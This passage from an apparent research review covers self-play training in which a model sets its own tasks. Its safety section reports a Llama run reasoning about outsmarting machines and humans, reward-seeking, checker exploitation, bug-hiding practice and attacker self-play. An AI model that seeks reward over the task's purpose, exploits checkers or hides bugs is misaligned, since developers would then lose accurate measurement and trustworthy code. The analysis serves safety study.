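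*Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) similarly reports that a frozen proposer produced limited gains in models that answer questions by searching, and that scores fell on some of the benchmarks that need several searches. Runs of 45 solver steps, like R-Zero's, may end before a frozen proposer runs out of useful questions.

### Adapting the tasks without training the proposer

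Deng and colleagues keep the tasks matched to the solver but drop proposer training altogether. They start from a known mathematical result. Suppose a proposer has to earn as much reward as possible without straying far from the original model. Its ideal output then has a simple form:

new probability of a question ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The constant β sets how far the proposer can deviate. Training a proposer is one way to approach this distribution. Direct Self-Evolving Optimization approaches it by rewriting questions and selecting among the results.

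1. A frozen model writes 2,000 questions.
2. The same model rewrites each question, for example by adding a condition or by asking for the reverse of what the original asked.
3. The solver attempts the new version nine times, and the system scores its agreement with R-Zero's formula. A version with a higher score replaces the old one. A version with a lower score replaces it only with probability exp(change in score ÷ 0.1).
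4. After five passes through the questions, the solver trains on those with three to seven matching answers out of nine, using the most common answer as the label.

A question on which five of nine attempts agree scores 0.89, and one on which six agree scores 0.67. Ignoring the penalty for repetition, the system would accept a change from the first to the second about 11% of the time. Occasionally accepting a lower-scoring question lets it move away from one that no small change would improve.

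In one example, the frozen model rewrote a question about the remainder of a large power as one about the smallest exponent that satisfies a condition, and the score rose from 0 to 0.89. With the 4B model, rewriting raised the share of questions in the useful range from 51% to 69%.

After three rounds, the solvers averaged 28.3 (3B), 47.6 (4B) and 53.6 (8B) on the maths tests used in Deng and colleagues' rows of the table. Those scores are 0.7 to 2.4 points above their runs of R-Zero and 0.8 to 1.9 above an untrained proposer without rewriting. The method took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero on the same machine. The time saving is better established than the accuracy gain, since R-Zero was ahead with the 4B model after the first and second rounds.

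A frozen proposer can also be a model whose weights are unavailable. When Deng and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write and rewrite the questions, the 4B solver's average rose by another 2 points. Nearly all of that gain came from AIME 2024, where the solver got six of the 30 problems right instead of two.

They also proved that, in an idealised version of the method, a single attempt by the trained model will become nearly as accurate as the starting model's majority vote. Deng and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the trained model can produce answers the starting model couldn't.

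### New answers or more reliable ones?

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) names the two kinds of improvement. Capability expansion means the trained model solves a problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. Efficiency improvement means both can solve it, but the trained model does so more often. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

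Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90%, and lowers it on another from 5% to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Average pass rate before training | Average pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better with one attempt but far worse with 64, because it has stopped producing the rare right answers. Most benchmark results, including those in the table of proposers, are based on single attempts.

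Chae and colleagues ran this test in October 2025 on Absolute Zero's 3B and 7B Coder models, using two coding benchmarks and AIME problems. The trained models did better when given few attempts per problem, and the original models did better when given many. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mainly sharpened what the models could already do. The results show no sign of new abilities, but they don't establish that old ones were lost, because the trained models' deficit at many attempts was not statistically significant.

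An earlier study, which shares several authors with Absolute Zero, found a clearer deficit in models trained on human-written problems. Chae and colleagues suggest that a changing supply of tasks preserves more variety.

Other work on ordinary reinforcement learning points the same way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a 1.5B model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts, and on average about 24% of its attempts were correct. Short training mostly taught a model to put its answer in the required format. A modest gain in reasoning came only with a further 2,000 steps, which raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

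Some of R-Zero's gain may also be of this kind, because it starts from base models that haven't been trained to follow instructions and trains the solver for 45 steps. One of Huang and colleagues' experiments fits this reading. When they let the proposer write questions on any subject instead of telling it to write maths questions, the 8B model's maths average rose from 53.7 to 54.3, and the 4B model's fell from 49.9 to 49.6. Practice on mixed questions helped maths about as much as practice on maths did.

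The wider debate remains open. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that imitating a stronger model does raise pass@k at large k, which suggests that new knowledge has to come from outside the model. It also describes a tentative middle position, that reinforcement learning sharpens a model on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

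### Can training reach answers the base model never gives?

Chae and colleagues go further. They adapt a proof about reinforcement learning in general to argue, in three steps, that Absolute Zero cannot exceed its base model.

1. The solver trains only on answers that it has sampled itself. Each update multiplies the probability of an answer by a weight that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
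2. If an answer has probability zero, multiplying leaves it at zero. This holds after every update.
3. If the base model gives probability zero to every correct answer to a question, the solver will therefore never answer it correctly, however long it trains.

The proposer doesn't change this limit, because it chooses the questions and not the solver's answers. The only ways to get past it are to mix in answers from another source, force the solver to explore, or change the model or its tools.

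The logic is sound, but real models rarely meet the condition in step 2. A language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, unless the sampling settings cut off the unlikely ones. This also makes the strict definition of capability expansion almost impossible to satisfy, because a model with unlimited attempts would eventually produce any answer.

Chae and colleagues therefore add a version for answers with tiny probabilities. It limits the growth in the total probability of such answers to a fixed factor per update, and they conclude that this total stays negligible. But the growth can compound over many updates. If the factor were 1.1, Absolute Zero's 500 steps could multiply a probability by more than 10²⁰. The bound allows large growth, though it doesn't show that any occurs.

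The argument also treats the answers to each question as a separate list, but a neural network uses the same weights for every question. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments on wrong labels, less than 1% of the change in a model's answer to a question came from training on that question. An answer can therefore become more likely even if the model has never sampled it.

Suppose a proof needs four steps, and the solver finds each with probability 1%. It would complete the proof about once in 100 million attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward for it. If training on easier theorems raises its chance at each step to 50%, it completes the proof about once in 16 attempts. The base model could in principle have written that proof, but finding it would have taken more samples than is practical.

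*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that some outside structure must make such problems learnable before rewards can help. Its practical test is whether the model can solve previously unsolved problems when given the same large number of attempts.

### Theorems that plain reinforcement learning never proved

Self-Guided Self-Play, the Lean system with a Guide, comes closest to meeting that criterion. Reinforcement learning on the target theorems alone left 1,346 of them unproved after 4 million attempts, or about 1,200 per target. Self-Guided Self-Play proved about 130 of those 1,346, almost 10%.

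The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Self-Guided Self-Play had 8 million attempts, although it spent some of them on its own theorems. Second, Bailey and colleagues chose the 1,346 theorems because plain reinforcement learning had failed on them, so that method's score is zero by definition. A second run of plain reinforcement learning, with different random choices, would probably have proved a few.

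Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given other results from the same experiments. Self-Guided Self-Play was ahead of plain reinforcement learning throughout the run, and it also beat repeated sampling without training. It made steady progress on the 1,346 theorems from the start.

Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets the system proved. As the solver got closer to proving a target, the simpler theorems written for that target were more often suitable for training. They took this as a sign that the simpler theorems served as stepping stones. It could also reflect general improvement, since a better solver proves more theorems of every kind. But theorems written without reference to the targets gave no advantage over plain reinforcement learning, so the connection to the targets mattered in some way.

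*KARL* (2026), which describes the training of "knowledge agents", makes a stronger claim for reinforcement learning in general. After three rounds, the trained model's best of two attempts beat the best of 16 by the original model, GLM 4.5 Air. Sharpening could explain this, since training may only have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of solving it within 16 attempts, while one that solves it on 40% of attempts has a 64% chance within two. The trained model also solved some problems that had previously gone unsolved. This is better evidence of new abilities, but its strength depends on how many attempts the original model had.

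### Self-set tasks against human-written ones

Starting from the general Qwen2.5 7B model, Absolute Zero scored half a point higher than SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained on 8,500 human-curated maths problems, but lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on 57,000. On these figures, training on tasks the model set itself worked about as well as training on the smaller collection and less well than training on the larger one.

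OPT-Zero had an easier target, because worked examples of planning problems are scarce and expensive. The models it was compared with trained on between 10,000 and 200,000 examples, and one of those datasets was prepared by 12 experts and a stronger model. OPT-Zero scored a tenth of a point below the best of these models.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the gains from the two kinds of data add up. After each round of R-Zero, they trained a copy of the solver on a public collection of labelled maths problems.

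| Rounds of R-Zero | 4B, R-Zero only | 4B, then human data | 8B, R-Zero only | 8B, then human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.58 | 48.99 | 48.64 | 53.15 |
| 1 | 48.06 | 50.55 | 52.39 | 54.92 |
| 2 | 48.44 | 51.34 | 53.24 | 55.62 |
| 3 | 49.07 | 49.62 | 53.62 | 56.84 |

The paper's headline gain for the 4B model, 2.35 points over human data alone, came after the second round, and a third round cut it to 0.63. The 8B model was still improving after three rounds.

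The 4B baseline is also in doubt, because elsewhere the paper lists the 4B model's score on each test after training on human data alone, and the seven maths scores average 50.55, not 48.99. The best result is only 0.8 points above 50.55. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start gave an average of 51.0.

Explorer-Zero gives clearer evidence for combining self-set and human-written tasks, since training on self-set tasks and then human-written ones did best on all three of its benchmarks. On their own, human-written tasks usually matched or beat self-set ones. The main exception is Self-play SWE-RL, which beat training on human-written issues from the same starting point. Its proposer worked from whole software projects written by people.

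### Small models and short runs

Every comparison of trained and untrained proposers in the table used a model of 3 to 8 billion weights. Absolute Zero's largest published model has 14 billion, and Explorer-Zero's has 30 billion. Most runs were also short. Absolute Zero ran for 500 steps, the reruns in *CompassPlay* for 200, and R-Zero and Deng and colleagues' method for 45 solver steps. The Lean run was the exception, with more than 230 passes through its targets. Bailey and colleagues kept the model's size fixed at 7 billion weights, and they expect a larger proposer to write better theorems but did not test this.

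Google DeepMind used a frozen Gemini model to propose training tasks for SIMA 2 and, according to Bailey and colleagues, for AlphaProof. The success of these systems suggests that practice on tasks written by a capable model can work, but it provides no evidence that training the proposer would have helped.

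## What safety problems come with self-set training tasks?

Teams that train models on self-set tasks have mostly measured maths and coding scores, and have studied the models' behaviour far less often. The direct evidence of a safety problem is one worrying passage from one training run. The other evidence comes from related kinds of training, or from theories that apply to self-set tasks only by inference.

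### The "uh-oh moment"

In Absolute Zero's run with Llama 3.1 8B, the model was inventing a program for the solver when it described its aim as outsmarting both intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and cite it as a reason for research on safety-aware training. They report that the model "occasionally" produced concerning reasoning, but they don't give a rate.

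A full run produces up to 96,000 proposals and about as many solver answers for training. If one in a thousand contained such a passage, there would be nearly 200, and a researcher looking through the output could easily find one. A single example shows that the model can write such a passage, but not that training made it more likely to. Llama may have written them just as often before this training, since it had already learned from human text that included stories about machines that outwit people. The prompt also describes the exercise as an I.Q. test, which is close to the subject of outsmarting people. To show an effect of training, researchers would have to count such passages at several points in the run and compare the counts with those from a run on human-written tasks.

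The passage still matters because the code executor checks only the proposed program, not the reasoning before it. If the program is valid and suitably difficult, the update makes the whole response more likely, including that reasoning.

### How an unrewarded habit can spread

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for an update that makes each response more or less common in proportion to its reward, the equation is:

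change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with high rewards. Suppose 10% of a proposer's responses contain boastful reasoning, and these receive an average reward of 0.6, while the others receive 0.4. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and the average reward is 0.42, so one update raises the share of boastful responses from 10% to about 14%. If the gap in reward stayed the same, the share would pass 85% after ten updates, even though the reward has no term for boasting.

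The researchers tested the equation in a simulation where a hidden quality determined each answer's reward and a separate trait was only correlated with that quality. They varied the strength of the correlation and how common the trait was at the start. The equation closely predicted how the trait changed over repeated GRPO updates. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread, however strongly it was linked to reward.

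A proposer earns more when the solver fails more often, so reasoning about how to outwit the solver could plausibly correlate with higher rewards. Nobody has shown that it did in the Llama run, and without that correlation the equation predicts no growth in such reasoning.

Some self-set tasks directly reward a skill that could be harmful. In Self-play SWE-RL, one model practises both hiding bugs in working software and repairing them. It is unclear whether this makes the model more likely to hide bugs in ordinary work, and repair scores don't measure this.

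### Agents that change themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it misevolution when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to undesirable or harmful results. They found it to be widespread, even in agents built on strong models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of earlier work, and others introduced security weaknesses into tools they wrote and reused.

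Both examples concern what an agent stores and reuses, while proposer–solver training changes the model's weights. The examples are a reason to test whether such training makes a model less safe, but they don't show how large the loss of safety would be. Measuring it would require giving the same model the same harmful requests before and after it trains on its own tasks. For comparison, a second copy would need to train for equally long on human-written tasks, because any further training might weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

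The starting model also affects how easily a drop in refusals can be detected. R-Zero starts with base models, which refuse few requests even before this training. A drop would be easier to detect in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which G-Zero uses.

### Would a widening curriculum favour reward-seeking?

A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Reward-seeking is a more general version of this problem, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that, whatever the task is meant to achieve. Such a model may behave well in training and badly when the reward is absent or easy to exploit.

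*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a small mathematical model to ask when training would produce this. It divides attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't:

expected reward = P × S + (1 − P) × L

P is the share of attempts that involve such reasoning, S is the average reward of those attempts, and L is that of the others. L depends on what the post calls "local skill", meaning tricks and knowledge that help in one environment but transfer poorly to others.

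Suppose a run has a budget of 1,000 attempts. In a single environment, all 1,000 give practice in the local skill. Spread evenly over 100 environments, they give only ten attempts at each local skill, but all 1,000 still give practice in a strategy that works everywhere. More variety therefore favours the general strategy. In the post's simulations, a model that rarely reasons about reward at the start needs more varied training before reward-seeking takes over, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate.

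The conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, mainly that reasoning about reward already helps a little at the start and transfers at least as well as the local skills. Careful arithmetic also transfers well, and it is what the training is supposed to teach.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes this kind of argument more general. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

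A self-widening curriculum might fit this prediction unusually well. Absolute Zero and R-Zero both push the proposer towards new tasks and away from those the solver has mastered, so a trick that works on only one kind of task soon stops being useful. The checker, however, stays the same throughout. Absolute Zero's full scoring rule gives −0.5 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a formatting error, so learning the format helps on every task. Learning the format is harmless, but a model that learned to exploit the checker would benefit just as widely.

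This is an inference, and proposers tend to drift towards repetitive tasks, which counts against it. A curriculum that has collapsed onto one kind of puzzle would instead favour tricks that work only on that kind of puzzle. Varied tasks also don't guarantee varied environments. Three types of question about short Python programs may be too similar to count as many environments in the theory's sense.

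Experiments on ordinary reinforcement learning give mixed support for the underlying worry. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

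*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why the results differ. Neither experiment used self-set tasks, but the method would suit them. A team could train one copy of a model on a fixed set of tasks and another on a widening set, then compare how often each sides with the grader.

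### What people no longer see

A proposer writes its tasks during training, so people can't read them before training starts, as they could with human-written tasks. A second run would also produce different tasks. The tasks depend on the solver's earlier results, which makes it harder to trace strange behaviour in the trained model to a particular kind of task.

Yang and colleagues divide the change into five levels. At the first, people judge individual answers. At the second, they supply reusable ways of judging. At the third, rewards no longer depend on human evaluation. At the fourth, which includes proposer–solver training, tasks also stop depending on continued human design. The fifth is an idealised loop in which the model, rewards, tasks and environments all change together. Yang and colleagues warn that in such a loop the parts may adapt to one another while results on independent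 tests stagnate or decline.

People still choose the seed that starts the loop, but this seems to give them only weak control, since a richer seed made little lasting difference to Absolute Zero's coding scores. The proposer's prompt probably has more influence because it applies at every step.

The data gate gives firmer control because a rejected task never reaches the solver. But it can enforce only rules that someone has thought of and a program can apply, and the gap in Absolute Zero's list of banned modules shows how easily people can miss one.

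The checker decides which answers earn reward, and people can keep it outside the training loop. Executors and proof checkers, for example, stay fixed while the model changes. But J-Zero also trains its judge, so the judge's standards can shift during the run.

Reading a sample of the tasks can reveal problems that nobody wrote a rule for, which is how Bailey and colleagues found the padding in their Lean theorems. But a small sample can miss rare problems. If 1% of 96,000 tasks share a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one task in 10,000 has the fault, the chance is 3%, and a reader would need to sample about 30,000 tasks to reach 95%.

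A fault that develops in the last 50 of 500 steps affects only a tenth of the run, and if people read the tasks only after training, the model has already learned from them. Sampling tasks regularly during training would catch the fault earlier. Reading tasks one at a time can also miss repetition, since each of R-Zero's questions about arranging letters looks reasonable by itself.

Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the model's ability, the accuracy of the reward and the quality of the tasks separately. R-Zero shows why a single score isn't enough, since its 4B model's maths score kept rising for three rounds while its labels got worse. Auditing also gets harder as tasks approach or exceed the level of human experts. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may then need a model's help to find the errors, and a model that resembles the solver may share its mistakes.

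### Mechanical checks and their limits

The best safety argument for systems like Absolute Zero is that their reward comes from a real environment, which Zhao and colleagues argue helps prevent a model from exploiting a learned judge. Absolute Zero checks answers by running Python programs, so a confident explanation that might raise a judge's score doesn't change the result.

A mechanical check can have loopholes too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports experiments with four training games, each with a deliberate flaw. The flaws involved behaviour that depends on context, a measure that stands in for the real goal, tampering with the reward, and models that evaluate themselves. Models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to.

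When a proposer writes both the environment and its test, new loopholes can appear throughout training. Absolute Zero is less exposed to this problem because people wrote the checker and the proposer supplies only programs and inputs. But the checker tests only the answer, so a solver can be right about every program while its reasoning moves further from what its developers would want.

Self-play can also be used to make models safer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses it to train an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a defender, which learns to respond safely. A fixed collection of attacks eventually becomes too easy, just as a fixed set of maths problems does, but an attacker that learns can look for new weaknesses.

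But a program can't check whether an answer is harmful by running it, so a person or a learned judge has to decide, which makes the reward easier to fool than Absolute Zero's. A defender rewarded only for avoiding harm could refuse every request, so it also has to practise answering harmless ones. The attacker raises the same concern as the proposer that inserts bugs. If the same model plays both roles, it gets extensive practice in writing attacks while learning to resist them.
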